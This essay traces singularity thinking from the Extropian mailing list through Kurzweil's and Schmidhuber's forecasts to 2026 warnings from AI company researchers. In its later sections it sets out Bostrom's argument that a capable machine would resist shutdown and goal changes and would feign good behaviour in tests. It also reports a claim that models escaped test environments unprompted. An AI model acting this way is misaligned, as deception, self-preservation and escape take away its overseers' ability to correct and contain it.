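Several of these critics belonged to the Extropians, a largely libertarian group of transhumanists. According to *The Extropian Creed*, More and a friend printed fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and started an e-mail list in 1991. The group was officially secular, and in *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) based its values on human well-being "rather than on an external religious authority".

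Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American, was seventeen in the autumn of 1996, when he was promoting his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the list. The essay starts from the rule of thumb that computers double in speed every two years. If machines as capable as people take over the research, they complete the first doubling in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' work takes them one year, and the work after that takes six months:

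2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Their speed becomes infinite in four years. This is a finite-time singularity like von Foerster's, and it follows from assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of work and that manufacturing never causes a delay.

Yudkowsky also offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life". He didn't know what the ultimate good was, but he thought that much more intelligent minds would be better at finding out. Until they did, the most useful thing anyone could do was help create them. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he took this argument to its conclusion, declaring that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". If superintelligent beings exterminated people, he wrote, they would have reasons so good that the victims would agree if they were intelligent enough to understand.

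Yudkowsky inferred that a superintelligence would be good from its intelligence alone, whereas believers who trusted a God whose judgements they could not understand had often first been told that God is good. He admitted that his inference required moral questions to have true answers, and that if they did not he could be "suicidally wrong". Bostrom, writing in the same collection, saw no reason why a superintelligence should not devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that. Yudkowsky later abandoned his argument and became known for warning against the risk he had been willing to take.

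Yudkowsky wanted the idea to spread quickly, and drafted a fifteen-point outline for a letter to the public. Point 14 was "Singularity provides Interim Meaning of Life" and point 15 was "History is about to end". A list member who signed himself Hal was unsure about point 14 because, on some definitions, nobody can know what life after the Singularity would be like, including whether it would have more meaning. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied on 30 November that he was not asking for a debate. He explained that an idea takes hold when a person's existing beliefs come to depend on it. He believed what he was saying, but evidently also knew which human need he was appealing to.

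### "The Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity"

Two days later, Sandberg protested on the list against "singularity-worship" and said there was no more evidence that the Singularity was inevitable than that the dictatorship of the proletariat was. Forste (1996) agreed in *Singularity-worship* and complained about all the discussion of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". The Rapture is the name many American evangelicals use for the moment in Paul's letter to the Thessalonians when living believers rise into the clouds.

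The critics worried mainly that the idea would make people idle. Rogers (1996), another member, called the Singularity an excuse for doing nothing because "the Singularity will do it". Sandberg (1996) guessed that the idea would make 95 percent of people passive, although the member he was answering found it one of the strongest motives possible. A 1994 passage in *Science Fiction Eye*, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, had already described belief in the Singularity as an illness whose sufferers thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

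Yudkowsky answered on the evening of 2 December. He could see why his view looked like "religious ecstasy" to the others, but he said it came from his experience of reading people cleverer than himself and failing to keep up, not from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". He also denied that he was telling anyone to wait, since he wanted people to create superhuman minds as soon as possible. This is a fair reply to the charge of idleness, but he left nearly everything else to those minds, including whether they could revive people whose bodies had been frozen after death. Such a revival would resemble the resurrection of the dead, though only for people who had arranged to be frozen.

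Later that month, Hara Ra (1996) remarked that the discussion "becomes theology" if one replaces "Powers", Yudkowsky's word for superhuman minds, with "God". So Yudkowsky almost certainly knew of the comparison when he called the last stage of the Singularity "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn" in 1998. He meant the names partly as a joke, but he was serious about the event.

More made the objection most carefully. He understood the attraction of the Singularity because he had given up religion as a teenager and looked to science for transcendence instead. In 1998 he wrote that the Singularity joined technological excitement to "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". In a 2002 exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he warned of "Passive Singularitarians" who would wait for other people's work to save them. He already knew supporters of longer life who neither exercised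 nor ate well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He thought the danger was greatest when people believed that the Singularity was inevitable and expected it on a particular date. He also worried that Vinge's talk of change in the blink of an eye, almost the same phrase Paul had used about the resurrection, came close to promising a "Future Rapture".

Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity but reversed the comparison. He suggested that perhaps people long for salvation because they dimly anticipate the Singularity, and that religions have hijacked that longing. He offered no evidence, and the same reasoning would work for any hope.

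Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist, was more relaxed about the comparison with religion. In 1998 he called one version of the Singularity an approximation to the parousia and regretted only that the predicted dates fell so near those of "the superstitious". Broderick (2012) described the event as "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both".

The joke became famous as "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase usually credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. In his *The Cassini Division* (1998), the narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, uses the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to mock the Outwarders, people who want to leave their human bodies behind. Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow used the better-known wording as the title of a 2012 novel. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online conversation about that novel, Stross says that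 MacLeod had picked the phrase up elsewhere, but he could not remember where. Forste's aside of December 1996 makes the same joke in different words, but no use of the phrase itself before MacLeod's has a firm date.

MacLeod's mockery is less simple than the phrase suggests, because the Outwarders in his novel turn out to be right and become superhuman machine minds. Ellen's side treats them as an enemy to destroy. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) recommended the book to the Extropians and told them that "People like us are clearly the bad guys".

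## The singularity as a forecast: Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, 1999–2026

Vinge had given a range of years for the singularity without charts to support it. Ray Kurzweil (born 1948), an American inventor, produced dozens of charts. He had built a machine that read printed books aloud to blind people and an electronic keyboard that sounded like a grand piano. At the time of his Playboy interview, *Ray Kurzweil* (2016), he was leading a team of more than forty at Google. He had noticed that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he began studying trends in the 1970s.

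In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defined the Singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and dated it to 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his theory the law of accelerating returns. The argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) runs roughly as follows:

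1. Evolution uses the products of one stage to make the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's.
2. Better tools work faster, so progress speeds up exponentially.
3. Success attracts money and labour, so the rate of growth also grows.
4. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out, but people then switch to another.
5. Technology continues biological evolution, so the same law covers both.

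The step from better tools to exponential growth is the weakest because the remaining problems may get harder as the tools improve. Hanson had made the same point about self-improving minds.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the calculating speed a thousand dollars would buy with each of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, which supports his claim that people find a new method when an old one reaches its limits.

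He also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure seems to come from this sum:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Kurzweil's calculation counts each decade at the speed reached by its end. If the speed rose smoothly instead, the total would be just under 15,000 years of progress. Progress in general has no unit, so Kurzweil estimates it from how often important events happen, and his figure depends on which events someone has listed as important.

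### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth never becomes infinite. He expects growth that will merely look vertical to people with unenhanced brains, so his dates mark thresholds he chose.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 depended on advances in both hardware and software. He estimated that simulating a brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second. To be cautious, he used the higher figure, which he expected supercomputers to reach by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. He thought the software would come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the forecast, in which AI can "do everything that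 any human being can do" by 2029.

The 2045 date comes from a sum in the third chapter of the 2005 book. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ calculations a second make 10²⁶. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on it:

(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations a second

The machines built in a single year would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. Kurzweil considered placing the Singularity in the early 2030s, when a year's new machines would equal all those brains, but decided that the change would not be profound enough. If capacity doubles every year, lowering the threshold from a billion times to a million would bring the Singularity forward by ten years.

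### A universe that wakes up

Kurzweil divides history into six epochs according to what carries information, which is atoms in the first, then DNA, brains and technology in the next three. The Singularity begins in the fifth, when human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, this intelligence spreads out from the earth and reorganises "dumb" matter into the best computers physics allows, until the universe "wakes up". Unlike Tipler's theory, this forecast doesn't require a collapsing universe or infinite computation. Kurzweil gives no date for the last epoch because he is not sure that the speed of light is an absolute limit. He calls it the universe's destiny, but a century of improvement in computers is weak evidence for a prediction about distant galaxies.

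Kurzweil's parents, Jewish refugees from Austria, sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children studied one religion for six months and then moved on to the next. He says the religion he really grew up with was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

In the seventh chapter of the same book, he argues that evolution produces more and more knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, all of which believers describe God as having without limit. He concludes that evolution moves towards God without ever arriving, and that freeing the mind from its biological limits is therefore a spiritual undertaking. He also prints a conversation in which Bill Gates asks whether the new religion they are discussing has a God. Kurzweil replies that it does not yet but will, because a universe full of intelligence is as close to God as he can imagine. Unlike Teilhard's Omega, which Teilhard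 insisted must already exist, Kurzweil's God comes last and created nothing.

Kurzweil rejects the comparison with religion. The writer George Gilder had called his views a substitute for people who had lost their traditional faith. Kurzweil granted some apparent similarities, but answered that he had been trying to time his inventions, not looking for a new faith, and that the Singularity requires understanding rather than belief. This is a fair account of how he reached the idea, but a belief that began as a way to time inventions can still come to serve as a religion. He also describes the Singularity as neither utopian nor dystopian, since he expects it to increase people's power to destroy as well as to create.

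Kurzweil also hopes to recreate his father Fredric, a conductor who died in 1970, and has kept Fredric's papers for that purpose. The 2024 book describes a chatbot that answers questions with sentences Fredric wrote.

### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, helped invent a type of neural network that later became standard in speech recognition. In 2006 he calculated his own date. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega point" for the moment when the intervals between major events shrink to nothing.

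He began with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later. Gödel, Turing and Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing about a century after that, and the World Wide Web followed after another half-century, in 1990. If the intervals continue to halve, the remaining ones add up to

25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... = 50 years

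which leads to 2040. To get this pattern, Schmidhuber had to treat the transistor as predictable, incremental progress.

He then extended the pattern to all of human history, with a lifetime of 80 years as his unit. The major events should fall 2ⁿ lifetimes before 2040, where *n* starts at 9 and drops by one with each event.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Years before 2040 | Date | Some of his events |
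|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁹ = 512 | 40,960 | about 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 2⁸ = 256 | 20,480 | about 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 2⁷ = 128 | 10,240 | about 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 2⁶ = 64 | 5,120 | about 3100 BC | Writing |
| 2⁵ = 32 | 2,560 | about 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 2⁴ = 16 | 1,280 | 760 | Printing in China |
| 2³ = 8 | 640 | 1400 | Mongol empire, guns, Renaissance |
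| 2² = 4 | 320 | 1720 | Steam engines |
| 2¹ = 2 | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity |
| 2⁰ = 1 | 80 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| 2⁻¹ = ½ | 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web |
| 2⁻² = ¼ | 20 | 2020 | Left open |

The next dates are 2030, 2035 and mid-2037. As with a hyperbola, infinitely many dates come before the end, and from the fifteenth halving after 1960 onwards they all fall on the last day.

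Schmidhuber allows an error of not much more than 10 percent for each date. Margins that wide on either side of his dates cover about three years in every ten, so an event picked at random has a fair chance of fitting. Some of his events still fall outside them. The Mongol empire was at its height around 1280, 760 years before 2040 rather than the 640 his pattern requires, and the Web began fifty years before 2040 rather than forty.

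The older events also barely constrain the date. Moving the Omega point from 2040 to 2006, the year of the paper, changes the interval since agriculture began by a third of one percent. The forecast therefore depends on the last few events, and people disagree most about which recent events were important.

Schmidhuber admitted that he might be finding the patterns he wanted, since he was born in 1963, was keen to see the Omega point, and could not expect to live long past 2040. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noted the printing press in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the historian would have predicted the end of history around 1540.

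Schmidhuber suspected that the pattern might come from memory. People may give as much room in their memories and history books to the period between two and four lifetimes ago as to the period between one and two. Because the older period is longer, only its most important events survive, so events always seem to speed up towards the present. He thought this might be why "there has never been a shortage of prophets predicting that the end is near".

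### Charts that always end today

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", has a similar problem. It plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, with years before the present on the horizontal axis and years until the next event on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, and the events lie close to a straight line.

Much of the biological half of the list traces one line of descent through reptiles, mammals, primates, apes and the genus *Homo* to modern humans. Each group is a branch of the one before. The steps get closer together when people trace their own ancestry in ever finer detail, and tracing a beetle's ancestry would give a different list.

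Kurzweil replied that the trend does not depend on his own choices, because fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same acceleration. Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, had collected most of this material and was less confident about it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he admits that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One had arrived without dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. A biology professor had posted a third online as a class assignment. Schmidhuber's objection is more serious. The list-makers all lived at about the same time and probably shared the same bias, so their agreement may only show that people forget in the same way.

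Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, criticized the chart in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He pointed out that the chart stops thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, it put the singularity at the present day. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity in that year, although Franklin had died by then.

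Suppose, for example, that people remember events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 400, 200 and 100 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's scales that reaches zero today. People with the same habits of memory would have drawn the same line in any century. But Kelly goes too far when he blames the scales alone. Events exactly a hundred years apart would form a flat line, so the chart does show that the listed events come closer together, though not necessarily that change itself has sped up.

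In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend a line into the future on a logarithmic time scale. He said the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right about the mathematics, but this also means nobody can use "Countdown to Singularity" to predict when any future event will happen.

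Kurzweil had a better answer to Kelly's claim that every point on an exponential curve looks alike. He argued that only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, even though the curve had the same shape. He agreed that the Singularity is not a single event and compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see.

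Kelly also argued that people recognise such a change only afterwards, just as the people who gradually acquired language did not notice anything special happening. He still held this view when the historian Nils Gilman interviewed him twenty years later. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) describes Kelly's view that the AI singularity will always be about to happen. Kelly saw some truth in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds", and found it rather silly that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with nothing in between. He is religious and dates his conversion to an Easter morning in Jerusalem, but he does not believe in a perfect world. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects things to get slightly better while each improvement brings new problems.

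### Does growth level off?

Kurzweil explains exponential growth with a story about a lake. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of the lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The story also illustrates Modis's main objection, because the pads stop growing once no open water is left.

Modis holds that natural growth follows an S-curve, or logistic curve. The growth rate is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room left below a ceiling, so the curve starts like an exponential and then flattens. The two are hard to tell apart at first, differing by 15 percent only when the S-curve has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling. Modis concluded that a trend whose effects are just becoming dramatic probably has no more than a sevenfold to fourteenfold increase left.

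Kurzweil had conceded that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he expected each to give way to another. He thought the ultimate limit so distant that growth would reach it only after the Singularity. Modis answered that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't establish when growth will flatten. The limits he forecast have held up badly. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by less than a factor of eight. Intel's Poulson, the new processor he cited as evidence, had 3.1 billion, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. He also expected internet use outside America and Europe to stall at about a third of the population, a level it passed long ago.

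Modis's milestone forecasts did better for a time. He had grouped 302 events into 28 major milestones. If their spacing kept shrinking exponentially, new milestones of equal importance were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. If change instead followed an S-curve, the next two were due in 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022, Modis (2024) noted that none of the five milestones due by 2021 had appeared.

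After ChatGPT's release, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted. He now expects the next milestone in about 2050. ChatGPT suggested 25 of the 128 events in his new collection, so AI helped select the data in which AI counts as a milestone. He also assumes that all major milestones are equally important, and calculates the change each one brought by dividing that importance by the years until the next, so events that are closer together bring more change by definition. Modis once wondered, as Schmidhuber had, whether the acceleration was only an effect of how people remember the past. He now thinks that the greatest events are not forgotten.

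### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil also made many predictions that people can check without a list of milestones. One of the oldest, in *Accelerating Intelligence*, was that computers would "disappear" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina. The others in the table come from his 2005 book.

| Prediction | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers disappear into glasses and contact lenses | 2009 | Wrong; most people carry a screen |
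| A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Drugs let people eat freely without gaining weight | About 2010–2015 | Effective drugs came around 2021, but they reduce appetite |
| Scientists understand every region of the brain in detail | About 2025 | Wrong; the first full wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain dates from 2024 |
| Software models human intelligence effectively | Mid-2020s | Largely right about the ability, wrong about the method |
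| A computer passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Passed in short conversations in 2025 |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | No sign of it |

Kurzweil's forecasts about machine intelligence have held up best. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing a human character, as the human 73 percent of the time. In 2002 Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a harder test, with two-hour interviews, by 2029. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. They cannot yet do everything that people can, and robots are still far behind people at most manual work. But the 2029 date, which Kurzweil first gave in 1999, looks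 far more reasonable now than it did then.

Kurzweil was less accurate about how this would happen. Engineers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text rather than copying the brain region by region. Computing also got cheaper more slowly than he expected. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing speed a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would increase 256-fold in twenty years, compared with about a million-fold if it doubled every year. Companies made up much of the difference by spending far more, which fits his claim that success attracts money.

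Assessments of Kurzweil's overall accuracy differ widely. He judged 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 correct, but volunteers organised by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong rated a little over 40 percent of his predictions for that year true or nearly true. For 2019, they accepted about a quarter and judged more than half plainly false.

Kurzweil's predictions about the body matter most for anyone hoping to live until 2045, when he would be 97. In his 2024 book, he expects the best-informed and most careful people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by about 2030, meaning that medicine will add at least a year to their remaining lives every year. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy has risen by about three months a year since the mid-nineteenth century, though more slowly in recent decades.

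## From deliverance to extinction, 2000–2026

Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" the century's new technologies, and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the remark in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired*. Joy accepted most of Kurzweil's forecast and found it frightening. Over the next quarter-century, many others who had hoped for superhuman machines or were building them came to think that such machines might kill everyone.

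### Joy's essay

Joy met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar in 1998, where Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would merge with robots. Searle said they could not, because robots could not be conscious. But a machine can displace people without being conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of a draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book quotes a prediction that people will let machines make more and more decisions, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". Kurzweil names the passage's author only on the next page. He was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss the passage.

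Joy's own argument was mainly that robots, engineered germs and nanomachines might reproduce, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group could start a catastrophe. He thought defences against them might be just as dangerous. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies, and cited the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons as a precedent.

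He also recalled that Drexler's first book on nanotechnology had made him feel calm in the 1980s, because if abundance was coming anyway, he had less reason to stay up all night solving problems. Max More later warned of this kind of passivity.

Parts of Joy's essay have aged badly. He thought the breakthrough to machines that build things atom by atom would probably come within twenty years, but it hasn't. His precedent was weaker than he allowed, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Training the most capable AI also needs scarce chips and huge data centres, which makes it easier to monitor than Joy feared, at least until somebody publishes or steals the finished model. Brown and Duguid, two writers on technology, answered Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear generator in every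 home and pessimists expected nuclear war. They wrote that each side waited for "nirvana, or Armageddon" to prove it right.

### Clever machines with bad goals

In 1998 Yudkowsky was willing to see humanity replaced, because he thought a superintelligent mind would discover what was truly good and do it. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to build such a mind sooner. In essays from 2008 he described how he changed his mind. He had begun with a small worry that there might be no moral truth for the machine to find, so he looked for a fallback plan. As he worked on it, he became convinced that what he had treated as a fallback was the main problem. A machine could know everything about what people value and still have no goal of acting on it. He concluded that his original plan could have destroyed the world if he had been able to carry it out.

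Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. In his essay "Beyond the Reach of God", he argued that people who give up God often still assume that the universe will not let things go irretrievably wrong, although the laws of physics offer no such protection.

In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom gave the danger its usual name, existential risk, which he defined as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought this potential included becoming posthuman, which had been the hope of the 1990s, so his list of catastrophes includes futures in which people survive but never become posthuman. Bostrom also pointed out that people usually learn to handle risks by trial and error, which does not work if the first error kills everyone.

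His book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the argument at length. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, and it does not decide which goals to have.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep running, to resist changes to its goal and to acquire resources. A machine that wants only to make paperclips can't make them once someone has switched it off.
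3. A machine far more capable than people could get what it needs at their expense. It would not have to hate them. In Yudkowsky's words, people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".
4. Good behaviour in tests proves little, because a clever machine with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

The first step is a good answer to the young Yudkowsky, but it shows only that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals. Whether it would have them depends on how well people can train it, and the evidence on that is mixed. AI systems trained on human writing understand what people mean far better than the paperclip machine does, and they usually do what they are told. But a researcher quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) says that models from more than one developer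 have recently broken out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian)" aura. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suspect that his book still reflects a belief that history has a direction. Perhaps it does, but the argument about goals does not depend on that belief, because it concerns only what would follow *if* someone built a superintelligence.

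In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods behind current AI systems, and the heads of the leading AI companies. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General compared the threat to nuclear war.

### No judge and no elect

Christians who wait for the parousia believe that history will end well, at least for the elect, those whom God has chosen to save. In Bostrom's catastrophe no one is saved, because a machine that takes the earth apart for materials would kill people however kind they had been, including both its builders and those who campaigned against them. The catastrophe would fulfil no purpose of God or of history. It is also uncertain, and these writers estimate its probability, whereas Paul promised that Christ would return.

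The advice changes too. The servants in the parable cannot stop their master from coming home, so they stay awake and keep the house in order, whereas Bostrom's readers are supposed to prevent the event. That puts him nearer to the older prophets, and to von Foerster, than to the apocalyptic writers who thought God had fixed the date. It also makes the warning hard to check, because if people act on it and survive, nobody can easily tell whether it averted a real danger or was false from the start.

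### Altman, Yudkowsky and Thiel

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" is much more optimistic. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected AI systems to reach new insights in 2026, which they have, and robots to do useful work in the real world in 2027. He thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. But he asked companies to solve the problem of controlling AI before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

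This is close to the postmillennial hope of steady improvement. The event horizon is an awkward image for it, because anyone who crosses one inevitably reaches the singularity.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same year. They argue that engineers grow an AI system rather than design it. Training rewards certain behaviour, and nobody chooses the goals that come to produce it. Evolution similarly rewarded people for having children, and people then invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would probably want something strange, and would get it. They do not predict when this might happen. They want an international treaty, enforced by military means if necessary, under which nobody could run more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Their argument supports great caution better than it supports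 the certainty of the title, since unpredictable goals need not all be fatal. They have not entirely given up the old hope, as they suggest making human beings more intelligent first.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and newspapers obtained recordings. Thiel argued that the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising "peace and safety". Paul writes in his first letter to the Thessalonians that people will be saying this just before destruction comes. Thiel thought today's Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

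Thiel feared the world government that people might accept to prevent a technological catastrophe, though he did not deny that technology could cause one. This is a reasonable worry about a treaty as strict as the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose. But if warnings of disaster are a mark of the deceiver, nobody can use Thiel's theory to tell a true warning from a false one.

### Warnings from inside the companies

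Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026), he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, which counts against some readers' suspicion of a publicity stunt.

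Two colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". He said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees were the most worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and because they feared less responsible competitors, reasoning that Vinge had predicted in 1993.

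Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036, so he did not quite confirm Coxon's date, although Gilman reported Hubinger's figure as the odds for "this decade". Nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases, because there are none. It reflects how worried an informed person is, and is better evidence about opinion inside the company than about what will happen.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace that September. On 30 November he published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", in which he asked for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. His proposal would let governments block risky training and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January and said it would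 wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research on more capable ones.

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider can check the delay or the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Independent evaluators could partly meet that objection. But a waiting period is useful only if people can find what is wrong with a model before the period ends.

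### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Amodei and Coxon both worry about recursive self-improvement, the current name for the loop that Good described in 1965. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of such a process as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled work going into improvement, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is. AI that helps with research increases optimisation power, but an explosion requires optimisation power to keep growing faster than recalcitrance. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement needs one and a half times as much work, each wait is three-quarters as long as the last, and all the waits add up to only four times the first. If it needs three times as much work, progress slows down even though research keeps getting faster.

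The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster in 2026 than before, which may be a sign of such a process. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text during the first stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the acceleration, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

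OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The earlier period was also unusually slow by this measure. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. Models improved a great deal in those years through later stages of training, but loss does not measure that improvement. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the point with the figures below, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column is Anthropic's index of performance on many tests.

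| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

METR, an independent group in California that evaluates AI, published a report on 5 November that bears more directly on the loop. After eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, its researchers found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain that share is. Employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

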